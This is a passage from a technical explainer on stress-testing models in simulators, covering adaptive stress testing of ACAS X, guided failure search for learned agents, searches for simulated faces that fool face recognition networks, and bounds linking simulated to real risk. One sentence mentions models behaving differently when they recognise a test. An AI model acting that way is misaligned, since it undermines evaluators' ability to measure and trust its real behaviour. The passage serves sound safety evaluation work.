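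Suppose another driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976 at each step, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01 and speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. Over ten steps, a crash that takes one sharp speed-up is about 950 times as likely as one that takes three moderate speed-ups. The log probabilities of the ten steps add up to −7.1 for the first crash and −14.0 for the second, so the algorithm ranks the first higher.

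Ten uneventful steps total −0.24, which is 6.9 higher than the total for the more likely crash. If the penalty were below 6.9, the algorithm would therefore get its highest reward by causing no crash.

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It keeps a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. In each iteration, it follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance at the end, completes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update the estimated value of every step along the branch. It also gives rarely visited branches a bonus. Their version doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, and it controls only the seed of the simulator's random number generator.

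They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for likely near collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft and reported the results to the development team. In a variant called differential stress testing, they ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS in parallel and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. This is useful after a software update, when a developer mainly wants to know whether anything got worse.

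Other search algorithms can replace the tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. Corso and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning can need many runs and can be unstable in training. Many versions also need to observe the simulator after every step, which a large commercial simulator may not allow. Bayesian optimisation needs only a final score for each run, but it has to search the space of whole sequences of disturbances.

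### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

An agent that learned its behaviour may already have failed thousands of times during training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) used these failures to choose tests for two simulated agents. One drove a car around tracks whose shapes were described by 12 numbers, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid that had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and failed if the head dropped below 0.7 metres.

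During training, they recorded each starting condition, how far the training had progressed, how much random noise the agent's actions contained and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. The search then worked as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the test distribution.
2. Use the network to predict the probability of failure for each.
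3. Run the agent on the one with the highest prediction.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

The network can rate thousands of candidates in far less time than the simulator takes for one episode. Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task and computed the expected number of episodes to a first failure. The medians were:

| | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
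| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. For the median agent, another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have had a 6.5% chance of producing no failures.

Guided search produced smaller savings in time than in episodes because its network had to be trained. For driving, finding a first failure took 2.7 hours with random search and about 6 minutes with guided search, or 1.1 minutes excluding training. For the humanoid, it took 77 hours with random search and 76 minutes with guided search, including 70 minutes of training. Guided search was therefore about 60 times faster for the humanoid, compared with a 3,000-fold saving in episodes. With a slower simulator, training would make up a smaller share of the total time.

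#### The fastest search repeats one setting

In these tasks, the same starting condition can lead to a failure in one episode and not in the next. Uesato and colleagues show that if the tester knew the failure probability of every starting condition, the fastest way to see a failure would be to repeat the one with the highest probability. If that probability is q, each run fails with probability at most q whatever the tester chooses, so the average number of runs needed to see a failure is at least 1/q. Repeating the starting condition with the highest probability takes exactly 1/q runs on average, or five runs if the agent fails 20% of the time there.

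With a pass-or-fail loss, q is also the worst-case risk, so a tester who had to find the setting with risk q first would have to solve the harder problem of locating the maximum. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by drawing a random batch of settings and picking the one the network rates most dangerous. Drawing a new batch each time also gives some protection when the network wrongly rates a safe setting as very dangerous, because the search doesn't keep returning to it.

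Larger batches found failures in fewer episodes. With ten times as many candidates per batch, the median number of episodes fell to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. With a tenth as many, it rose to 23 and 173. All these figures are far below those for random search.

#### Why estimation improved much less

The team also used the network to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling and measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. Driving took 750 episodes instead of 11,000, a 14-fold reduction, and the humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction.

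A search needs only one failure, so the network has to recognise only one kind of dangerous situation, but an estimate has to include every kind that contributes much to the total. The proposal in the gust example missed the more common kind of failure, so its estimate was about a sixth of the true value, even though more than half of its runs failed.

If the sample includes a kind of failure that the network missed, that failure's large weight makes the estimate unstable. The proposal distribution uses the square root of the predicted failure probability, so a failure with a prediction of 0.01% gets 100 times the weight of one with a prediction of 100%. Uesato and colleagues take the good results as a sign that their network covered the main kinds of failure. They could check the estimates because they had run 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, but few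 testers with a slower simulator could run that many.

Better estimates also help a developer decide which version of an agent to release. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among those. The version chosen using the guided estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate didn't fall steadily during training, so the better version wasn't simply the latest one.

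#### Do weaker agents fail in the same ways?

The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which the failure probability is the product of the situation's difficulty and the agent's weakness. If an early agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples of difficult situations. The network may badly misestimate the final agent's overall failure rate, but the search uses only the ranking of situations, which in this example is the same for both agents.

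Training can break this assumption. An agent may learn to handle the situations where it used to fail but still fail in others, or it may develop a new weakness late in training. A simpler search in the same study, which replayed the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training, shows the first problem. It needed 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid agent, far fewer than random search. But for one of the five agents, none of the old conditions caused a failure. For driving, fewer than 20 old conditions were possible under the test distribution, and none of those caused a failure either. The network did better, probably because it could generalise to similar situations. The team accepts that the method won't be enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

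As a safeguard, they suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided estimate and using the plain estimate if its runs include at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs.

The team didn't test the cross-entropy method, reasoning that it needs a graded score and their tests recorded only whether the agent failed. But for the humanoid, the lowest height of the head during an episode would have been an obvious score to try. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement a graded score could have achieved without the earlier agents.

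### Searches that keep finding the same failure

A guided search tends to return to the first failure it finds, because nearby settings also look dangerous. A high proportion of failing runs can hide this problem, because it doesn't show how many kinds of failure the search found.

Moss and colleagues measured the effect on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other. They gave each combination of selection rules 90 runs and repeated the test five times:

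| Selection rules | Runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone concentrated on one kind of failure. Failure sampling alone found the most failures, but its error was six times that of the full method, which uses all three rules together. Exploration alone found few failures but was almost as accurate as the full method, though the full method also found a much more likely failure. In this problem, it clearly helped to run some simulations away from the known failures.

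Adaptive stress testing can have the same difficulty. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, point out that it finds likelier failures but doesn't necessarily explore the whole range. They propose generating failures of every kind, each as often as its true probability warrants. Let v(z) be the probability that a run now in state z will end in failure, and let p(x | z) be the normal probability of disturbance x, which leads to the next state z′. Their method draws disturbances with the adjusted probability

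$$\pi(x\mid z)=p(x\mid z)\,\frac{v(z')}{v(z)}.$$

Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of braking suddenly, and the chance of a crash is 50% if they do and 0.1% if they don't. Then v(z), the overall chance of a crash, is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006, and the method makes the driver brake suddenly in 83% of runs instead of 1%.

Multiplying the step probabilities over a whole run cancels every intermediate v, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The final state is a failure, where v is 1, and v at the start is the probability of failure. The product is therefore the run's normal probability divided by the probability of failure. Every run generated this way ends in failure, and each failure appears in proportion to its normal probability. Sampling one step at a time in this way gives the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

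Dynamic programming can compute v by working backwards from the crashes through the states that lead to them, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of cars. In the team's driving simulator, each car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 joint states and five cars have about 6 × 10¹⁴. For the five-car scene, the team therefore computed v for the test car paired with each of the other cars in turn, and trained a neural network to combine the results. Their method found more failures than plain sampling and the cross-entropy method in scenes with two and five cars. With five cars, v is only an approximation, so the generated failures no longer follow the exact proportions. The method could also miss crashes that need several cars to act together if the network fails to learn them.

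Some remedies that need less computation work with almost any search. Corso and colleagues' survey describes restarting the search in a new region once it stops improving, adding a term to the score that rewards covering new parts of the space, and rejecting new runs that are too similar to earlier ones. The last two require a measure of how different two runs are. The difference is simple to measure between two approach angles but much harder between two traffic scenes, where a large change in a distant car's position may not matter, while a small change in the timing of a turn signal may determine whether there is a crash.

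## What did the simulator test of face recognition models find?

Ruiz and colleagues used a guided search to find simulated faces that fool face recognition networks, including networks that accept almost every randomly generated face. They released the study in 2021 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2022, so its figures describe networks of that time, not current ones.

Most recent face recognition systems score close to 100% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that was long the standard benchmark, according to *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026). CFP-FP, a more difficult benchmark that pairs frontal and profile photographs of 500 celebrities, is the closest real equivalent of the simulated test.

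### The simulated faces

The simulator uses FLAME, a statistical model of the human head. FLAME starts from an average head and adds fixed patterns of variation, called components, each multiplied by a coefficient. The first two shape components roughly control the height and width of the face. Ruiz and colleagues allowed coefficients between −3 and 3. They varied 30 parameters in one experiment and 62 in another.

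Each run renders a frontal and a profile view of the same head. The loss is still one minus the cosine similarity of the two images, and the network fails if this loss exceeds T.

Some shape changes are hard to see from the front. Raising the fourth component tucks the jaw in, and raising the third makes part of the head protrude, which is much more apparent in profile. Ruiz and colleagues say that these changes make the pairs harder to verify, and that they match the ambiguous features of the faces their search found. Some rejections may therefore result from information missing from the frontal image as well as a weakness in the network. Showing the same pairs to people would help separate these explanations.

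### How the search works

The search draws settings from a normal distribution, called the policy, and gradually moves it towards settings with a higher loss:

1. Draw K settings from the policy, render a pair of images at each and compute the losses.
2. If a loss exceeds T, stop and return that setting.
3. Otherwise, adjust the policy so that settings with a high loss become more likely, and return to step 1.

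The adjustment in step 3 uses a policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. Let π_ω(ρ) be the probability density of setting ρ under the policy, where ω stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and let ℓ(ρ) be the loss. The expected loss rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\pi_\omega}[\ell(\rho)]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\pi_\omega}\big[\ell(\rho)\,\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(\rho)\big].$$

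The gradient of log π_ω(ρ) is the change in ω that most increases the density at ρ. Multiplying it by the loss gives settings with a high loss more influence. In the simplest version, only the policy's mean m changes, while its standard deviation s stays fixed. The usual update is then

$$m\;\leftarrow\;m+\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\ell_k-b)\,\frac{\rho_k-m}{s^2},$$

where η is a step size and b is a baseline, often an average of recent losses.

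Suppose there is one parameter, with m = 0, s = 1 and η = 5. The search draws 0.8, with a loss of 0.6, and −0.6, with a loss of 0.4. The baseline is 0.5. The mean moves towards the first draw, because its loss is above the baseline, and away from the second, because its loss is below. Both moves increase the mean, and its new value is 0.35.

The search needs only the losses, not the derivatives of the network or the renderer, so a tester could use it on a commercial network that returns only a similarity for each pair. Step 2 checks single runs, which for this renderer is the same as checking the expected loss.

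### What 99% and 36% measure

In the experiment with 30 parameters, Ruiz and colleagues report 99% accuracy under random sampling and 36% under search. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that performance collapsed.

The 99% is the share of randomly generated pairs that the network accepted. If a rejection counts as a loss of 1, the estimated mean risk is about 1% for the distribution the settings came from. The 36% is the share of 100 searches that ended without finding a failure. Each search tried many settings and found a failure if the network rejected even one pair. The 36% would fall if the searches ran longer, even with the same network.

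A fairer comparison gives random sampling the same number of attempts as a full search, which had 200 iterations. If the network fails on 1% of random pairs, 200 random draws have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of including at least one failure, while only 64% of the searches found one. Measured the same way as the search, random sampling would have an "accuracy" of 13%. Even if the 99% accuracy on random pairs were rounded down from 99.5%, 200 draws would find a failure 63% of the time, about as often as the search did.

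The 36% figure shows that the search can often find a failure and that the network fails at settings that a small random test could miss, but not that the search works better than drawing settings at random.

### Did the search save runs?

The larger experiment covered four networks. Failures were rarer there, so a guided search could help more. Among 1,000 uniformly drawn pairs, one network rejected none, another rejected one and a third rejected two.

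For the network with one rejection, the searches found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations. The table compares this with draws from uniform and normal distributions. The last column gives the chance of finding at least one failure in 200 attempts. For the searches, this is the share that succeeded.

| Method | Failures | Iterations or draws | Failure rate | Success within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
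| Directed search | 51 | 12,587 | 0.41% | 51% |
| Uniform draws | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 18% |
| Normal draws | 7 | 1,000 | 0.70% | 75% |

Ruiz and colleagues call their search much more effective than random optimisation and other sampling methods. Per iteration, it found failures about four times as often as uniform sampling did. However, uniform sampling found only one failure in 1,000 draws, so that ratio is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the uniform failure rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, which means the search could find failures anywhere from 0.7 to 160 times as often. A sample of 100,000 uniform pairs would probably have contained about 100 failures and given a much more precise ratio.

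Normal draws produced failures more often than the search did. The difference could be chance, since the 95% interval for seven failures in 1,000 draws is 0.28% to 1.4%, which includes the search's 0.41%. Still, the result suggests that much of the search's apparent benefit came from comparing it with uniform sampling. Normal draws produced failures seven times as often as uniform draws on this network, and more than eleven times as often on another. Both increases are larger than the fourfold gain from searching.

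An iteration may also contain more than one run. Ruiz and colleagues don't state K, the number of settings drawn before each update of the policy. If K is 1, an iteration takes as many runs as a random draw. If K is 10, the 12,587 iterations took up to about 126,000 runs, and the search found failures less than half as often per run as uniform sampling. The two methods find failures equally often per run when K is about 4.

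These figures don't rule out a real advantage, especially for networks whose failures are very rare. If the 49 unsuccessful searches all ran for 200 iterations, they took up 9,800 of the 12,587 iterations, and the successful ones averaged only about 55 each. Stopping unpromising searches earlier and starting new ones might therefore make the method noticeably more efficient. A test of this should count rendered pairs, not iterations, and should start both methods from the same distribution.

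### Spreading from one failure to a region

Ruiz and colleagues suspected that failures usually lie in connected regions, where small steps lead from one failing setting to another. Their other algorithm starts at a known failure, tests nearby settings, and repeats this from each one that also fails. A tester can use it to check whether a failure is isolated and to map related failures without starting a new search for each one.

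A developer can learn more from such a region than from a single face. If the network rejects one face with a tucked jaw but accepts every slightly different one, the failure may be a numerical accident. Fixing a failure is more likely to matter in use when the network rejects a wide range of similar faces.

The method only moves between neighbouring failures, so it can't show that the regions it finds are the only ones, or that most failures belong to a connected region. Covering a region also takes many tests when there are many parameters. With 62 parameters and one step up or down in each, a single setting has 124 neighbours, and each failing neighbour has neighbours of its own. The tester will usually map only part of the region.

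*Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hamdi and Ghanem, 2019) had already searched for regions, in a study of how object recognition networks respond to the camera's angle. Since a full grid takes too many runs when there are many parameters, its method starts with a small box around one setting and expands it while the network's confidence inside stays high. The same method can find boxes where the confidence stays low. But the update formulas evaluate the network at every corner of the box, and a box with n parameters has 2ⁿ corners. Two camera angles give only four corners, but 62 parameters give about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to evaluate.

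Hamdi and Ghanem also found small regions of failure surrounded by settings where the network was very confident. For example, a slight change in the viewing angle reduced one network's confidence that an object was a teapot from 100% to almost zero. An algorithm that searches outward from a known failure will not reach one of these regions if it starts in another.

Ruiz and colleagues plotted the shapes of the failing faces two components at a time. The failures were spread widely over the first two components, so neither the height nor the width of the face alone explained them. They were less evenly spread over the third and fourth components, and the search seldom found failures where both were near average. Ruiz and colleagues suggest running many searches restricted to that area to see whether it really is safer. This test would be useful, because the search may have found few failures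 there only because it rarely visited that area.

### The head-angle experiment

These failures are all on simulated faces. To connect them with real photographs, Ruiz and colleagues trained networks on real photographs, deliberately leaving out certain head angles, and then tested them on simulated faces turned to different angles. The networks did worse at the missing angles.

This is good evidence that the simulator can reveal a fault caused by real training data. The networks were not trained on simulated faces, so the obvious explanation for their errors at particular simulated angles is that their training data lacked photographs from those angles. Comparing the networks also helps rule out a defect in the renderer at some angle, which should affect a network whether or not its training data included that angle.

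Ruiz and colleagues chose head pose because software can estimate it from a photograph and because an angle means the same thing in the simulator and in reality. Pose also has few dimensions, so they could plot the network's performance as a curve. Face shape and texture have none of these advantages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a combination of 30 shape coefficients that causes a failure in the simulator would also cause one with a real person's face.

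They also knew which fault to look for. Leaving certain angles out of a network's training data creates a large and obvious gap, while the search is meant to find subtle faults that nobody expects. The experiment shows that a real weakness can appear in the simulator, but a useful test also requires that weaknesses found in the simulator are usually real. A match in the pattern of errors also doesn't mean that the simulated failure rate equals the real one.

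A wider check would run the same networks on simulated and real benchmarks and compare the results, as *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) recommends for synthetic face datasets. The paper also suggests comparing how much images of the same person vary in each dataset and how clearly different people are separated. If two networks rank in the same order on both benchmarks, the simulated benchmark is more useful for choosing between them, even if its error rates are too high.

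### Searches that got stuck and faces nobody has

Most unsuccessful searches ended at the edge of the allowed range, with one or more coefficients at −3 or 3. Ruiz and colleagues explain that these searches had reached a local maximum, where the faces were difficult for the network but not difficult enough to make it fail. The searches then had trouble moving away, especially with many parameters.

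With 60 coefficients between −3 and 3, about 99.8% of uniformly drawn settings have at least one coefficient within 0.3 of a limit. A policy that shifts many coefficients at once will therefore soon reach a limit on at least one of them. Widening the range would let the policy shift them further, but it would also produce stranger faces. A failure on a face that no human could have is of little use to a developer.

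Confirming a failure on a real face is harder still. Ruiz and colleagues admit that it is almost impossible to find a real person who closely matches a given simulated face, because shape and texture have so many dimensions. If the 60 coefficients are independent and normally distributed among real people, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a random person is within 0.5 of even the average face on every coefficient is about one in 10²⁵. The world's population is far too small to expect a match. Matching only the features that cause the failure would be more realistic, but the tester would first have to identify them.

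The simulator can also miss weaknesses that the network has on real faces. Ruiz and colleagues warn that bias in the face model may hide bias in the network. Shilova et al. (2026) give more specific evidence of this in *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction*, which examined how well FLAME and another common face model reproduce real noses. The errors for Caucasian subjects were of many kinds, while those for African and Asian subjects were mostly of one or two. The researchers conclude that both models pull features specific to ethnic groups towards the average face. A search can't find a network's failures on features that the simulator can't render.

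### Later tests of face networks

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) ran a related test with more realistic images in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*. They generated faces with StyleGAN, a neural network that produces photograph-like portraits, and varied pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They limited the changes so that, in their judgement, the person stayed the same. A face recognition network failed if it matched the altered face to someone else in a set of 100,000 generated people. Unlike the test by Ruiz and colleagues, this one detects confusion between people.

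They tested three widely used networks on 5,000 faces. One search method, PGD, follows the gradient towards a higher loss and stays within the limits. Another, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a failure, even if that change is outside the limits. The PGD columns give the share of faces for which the search found no failure:

| Network | PGD, a quarter of the limit | PGD, standard limit | PGD, eight times the limit | Failures FAB found within the standard limit |
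|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.3% | 84.9% | 4.1% | 3 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 95.4% | 76.9% | 12.6% | 10 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 93.3% | 71.0% | 7.3% | 13 |

ArcFace does best at the standard limit and worst at eight times that limit, so the ranking depends on how much change the tester allows. Pérez and colleagues set the standard limit by inspecting generated images, and they caution that larger changes may turn the face into a different person. Accuracy under search was also lower when there were more people to choose from, at around 85% with 5,000 people and around 70% with a million.

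The search method makes an even larger difference. PGD found failures within the standard limit for about 755 of the 5,000 faces with ArcFace, while FAB found only three. FAB has a different purpose, and the version in this test looked for ways to match each face to one of ten chosen people, so it was not designed to find as many failures as possible within the limit. But a tester who ran only FAB could easily have concluded that ArcFace almost never fails within that limit.

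Pérez and colleagues also tried to prove that the networks are safe within the limits. Their method, randomised smoothing, averages a network's answers over random changes to the attributes. If the leading identity has probability p_A and no other has more than p_B, the averaged answer can't change within a distance of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

standard deviations of the random changes, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the distance is 1.28. Few faces had a guarantee that covered the whole permitted range. They take this as proof that stronger searches could fool the networks, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A missing guarantee leaves open whether a failure exists. The guarantee also applies to the averaged network, not to the original one that a phone or an airport gate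 would use.

Another disadvantage of generated portraits is that an image generator may not preserve the person's identity, which a head model fixes by construction. *CounterFace* (2024), which presents a synthetic dataset for testing face recognition, notes that editing images with diffusion models, a common type of image generator, can make unintended changes and alter the person's identity. If the identity changes, the network may be right to reject the match.

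### Separating a model's weakness from the simulator's effect

A network may fail on a simulated image because it has never seen simulated images. A tester can rule this out by training the network on them. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes a rendering system that gives the tester full control over the training distribution. Its search starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for a failure nearby. It found one in over 71% of cases by changing the camera's position, by 1.83% on average, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting, by 6.52% on average. These failures are within the range of the training data, so unfamiliar images don't fully explain them. But the result applies to networks trained for the experiment, and a tester usually has to assess one that someone else trained on photographs.

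In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) tested networks on rendered objects. They started with easy conditions and kept only the images that each network classified correctly, so an object that a network couldn't recognise even in those conditions didn't count against it. They then changed one factor, such as the object's size or the camera's height, and measured the share of correct answers that stayed correct.

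The networks did much worse on the rendered images overall. The best one, a version of ConvNext, put the right label first for 86.6% of real test photographs but only 43.1% of the rendered set. That drop combines the effects of artificial images and of difficult angles, sizes and obstructions. A comparison between camera angles separates the two. The same network kept about 73% of its correct answers when the camera moved from a 45-degree view to one directly overhead.

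The method doesn't remove the simulator's effect completely. A rendered object may look convincing from one angle and artificial from another, so a wrong answer after the change could still come from the rendering. Each network is also scored only on the images it initially got right, so two networks may be scored on different objects. A weak network that recognises only the easiest objects could keep a high share of its correct answers.

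A tester could use the same approach for face verification by checking that the network accepts a simulated person at a slight turn of the head before testing the full profile. If the network rejects both angles, it might not be able to handle that rendered face at all. A rejection only in profile would be better evidence of a problem with the pose, although the tester would still need real photographs to confirm it.

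## When does risk measured in a simulator hold in the real world?

A simulated failure matters to a developer only if the model would also fail in the corresponding real situation. Similar average scores in simulation and on real data don't establish this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. The first face network that Ruiz and colleagues tested accepted 99% of random simulated pairs and scored 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and they remark on how close the two figures are. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the real benchmark, unlike the simulated test, includes pairs of different people and very few full profiles.

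### Four sources of error

A simulator's rendering or physics may be wrong. For robots that handle objects, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, surface textures, friction and contact physics as common mismatches. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulated car with a real one on a test track. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

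A simulator may generate situations in the wrong proportions even if every image is perfect. A tester who learns the true proportions can correct this error by reweighting the old runs.

The simulator may also lack a factor that matters in reality. The face simulator's 62 parameters don't cover spectacles or camera quality. On the test track, GPS error could make the car start from a slightly different place, and the driving software ran on a different computer than in the simulation, which could change its timing. Reweighting the simulated runs can't correct for a missing factor, because none of the runs include it.

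Finally, the labels may be wrong. A face renderer produces a label with each image. But when a neural network generates the simulation as video, the outcome isn't programmed, so a person or another model has to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded, which is difficult if an object vanishes halfway through.

A model's behaviour can also change because it recognises a test, a problem that the section on language-model agents covers.

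### A bound on the real mean risk

Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that covers all of these errors at once, and Ruiz and colleagues use it to relate simulated and real risk. It applies to a model h that answers 0 or 1. Let p be the distribution of real inputs and q the distribution of simulated ones, with g_p and g_q for the correct labels in each world. The real mean risk ε_p and the simulated mean risk ε_q then satisfy

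$$\epsilon_p\;\le\;\epsilon_q+d_1(q,p)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_p|g_q-g_p|,\;\mathbb{E}_q|g_q-g_p|\big\}.$$

The middle term, d₁, measures how different the two sets of inputs are. It is twice the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any group of images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no images in common. The last term is the average disagreement between the two sets of labels.

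The proof goes from the real world to the simulator in two steps. Replacing the real images with simulated ones, while keeping the real labelling rule, changes the mean risk by at most d₁. Replacing the real labelling rule with the simulator's then changes the mean risk by at most the share of images on which the two rules disagree.

We can express d₁ as the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell real images from simulated ones. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a on an even mix of the two, then d₁ = 4a − 2. Suppose the simulated mean risk is 2% and the labels disagree on 1% of images:

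| Best accuracy at telling real from simulated | d₁ | Upper bound on real mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 3% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 11% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 43% |
| 75% | 1 | 103% |
| 99% | 1.96 | 199% |

The bound exceeds 100%, and is therefore useless, once simulated and real images can be told apart with about 75% accuracy. For a loss between 0 and 1, adding half of d₁ is enough, but the bound is still 53% at 75% accuracy and 101% at 99%. Most people could tell the rendered heads in the face study from photographs at a glance, so the bound has no practical value there.

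The simulated result can still be right. If every simulated image had a small watermark that the model ignored, d₁ would be 2, but the model would behave identically in the simulator and in the real world. The bound has to hold for every model, including one that fails whenever it sees the watermark.

It is also hard to prove that the best possible classifier has low accuracy. If a tester trains a classifier that gets 52%, the best one does at least that well (apart from sampling error) but may do much better, so the true d₁ could be much larger.

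The bound also applies to averages over whole distributions, not to single settings. Suppose the simulator is extremely accurate, with a d₁ of only 0.002. Real use may still include a situation that makes up 0.1% of cases and never occurs in the simulation, and the model may fail in it every time. This would raise the real mean risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but the real worst-case risk would be 100%. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that they want to draw conclusions about individual examples, which the bound doesn't cover. They add that researchers normally use the bound for a model trained on simulated data, whereas theirs was trained on real photographs.

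### When a single failure carries over

For individual examples, Ruiz and colleagues propose a different condition. They assume a mapping τ that gives each simulator setting ρ a real counterpart ψ = τ(ρ). For head pose, the counterpart of a simulated 70-degree turn is a real 70-degree turn. The tester draws one simulated example at ρ and one real example at τ(ρ), with losses L_s and L_r. The simulator is informative if

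$$\Pr\big(|L_s-L_r|<\varepsilon\big)>\theta,$$

where ε is small and θ is close to 1. In words, the two losses are nearly always close. They call this a moderately strong assumption and offer the head-angle experiment as a case where it holds.

Under this condition, with the threshold T at 0.702 and ε at 0.05, if a simulated face pair has a loss of 0.80, then with probability greater than θ its real counterpart has a loss above 0.75, which is a failure. A simulated loss of 0.72 could correspond to a real loss of 0.68, which is a pass. A face search that stops at the first loss above T will often stop between T and T + ε, where the real result is uncertain, so it would be better to continue until the loss exceeds T + ε.

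The condition suits a deterministic simulator better than a random one. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of runs at some setting, both in the simulator and on the road. The simulator is perfect, but if the tester draws the two runs independently, one will crash and the other won't in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. With a loss of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, θ can't be higher than 68%. For random systems, comparing the risks at matched settings makes more sense than comparing the losses on single runs.

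It also matters whether the condition holds for every setting or only for most. If it fails for 1% of settings, a randomly chosen setting will usually satisfy it, but a search may find the exceptions.

### What matched settings guarantee

Suppose the simulated and real risks differ by at most η at every matched setting:

$$|r(\rho)-R(\tau(\rho))|\le\eta\qquad\text{for every }\rho\in C.$$

If the transfer condition holds at every setting and losses lie between 0 and 1, we can set η to ε + (1 − θ). For instance, with ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.95, the risks at any matched setting differ by less than 0.10.

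The two maxima then also differ by at most η:

$$\Big|\max_{\rho\in C}r(\rho)-\max_{\rho\in C}R(\tau(\rho))\Big|\le\eta .$$

This holds because the setting with the highest simulated risk has a real counterpart whose risk is at most η lower. The maximum real risk over matched settings is therefore at most η below the simulated maximum. The same argument, starting from the real counterpart with the highest risk, shows that the simulated maximum is at most η below the real one.

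Simulated and real risk may reach their maxima at different settings. The real risk at the simulated worst setting is still within 2η of the real maximum over matched settings, because simulated and real risk differ by at most η at each of the two settings.

All of this covers only real situations that have a simulated counterpart. The full real worst-case risk is the larger of two numbers:

$$\max_{\psi\in A}R(\psi)=\max\Big\{\max_{\psi\in\tau(C)}R(\psi),\;\max_{\psi\in A\setminus\tau(C)}R(\psi)\Big\}.$$

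If the simulated worst-case risk is 30% and η is 5 points, the worst matched real situation has a risk between 25% and 35%. The real worst-case risk is therefore at least 25%, but it could be 100% in a situation that the simulator can't produce. Even an accurate simulator can't show on its own that a model is safe everywhere, though it can show that a model is dangerous.

The tester also has to measure η, the largest mismatch over all settings. This is another worst-case problem, and it requires real trials. If the mismatch is below 5 points at all 299 randomly chosen settings, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it reaches 5 points at no more than 1% of settings. The mean risks in the simulator and the real world then differ by at most about 6 points, as long as the settings were drawn from the test distribution. This doesn't bound the difference in maximum risk, because the worst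 setting may be in the remaining 1%.

### Why a search finds the simulator's mistakes

A search for high simulated risk favours settings where the real risk is high, but it equally favours settings where the simulator exaggerates the risk.

Suppose a simulator has 10,000 settings and the model would fail in the real world at ten of them. The simulator reproduces nine of these failures. It also produces false failures at 50 of the other 9,990 settings, perhaps because two objects pass through each other. Its result is correct at 99.5% of settings, but 50 of the 59 failures it produces, or 85%, are false. A search that returns one of the 59 at random will most likely return a simulator error.

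Graded risks behave similarly. Write e(ρ) for the simulated risk minus the real risk at the matching setting. Suppose that across settings, the real risk and the error e are independent and roughly normal, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 percentage points, and that the error averages zero. Among settings whose simulated risk is Δ above average, the mean error is

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{2^2}{4^2+2^2}=0.2\,\Delta .$$

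When a setting's simulated risk is 20 points above average, the simulator therefore overstates that setting's real risk by 4 points on average, even though it has no bias overall. If the error varied as much as the real risk, half of the 20 points would be error on average.

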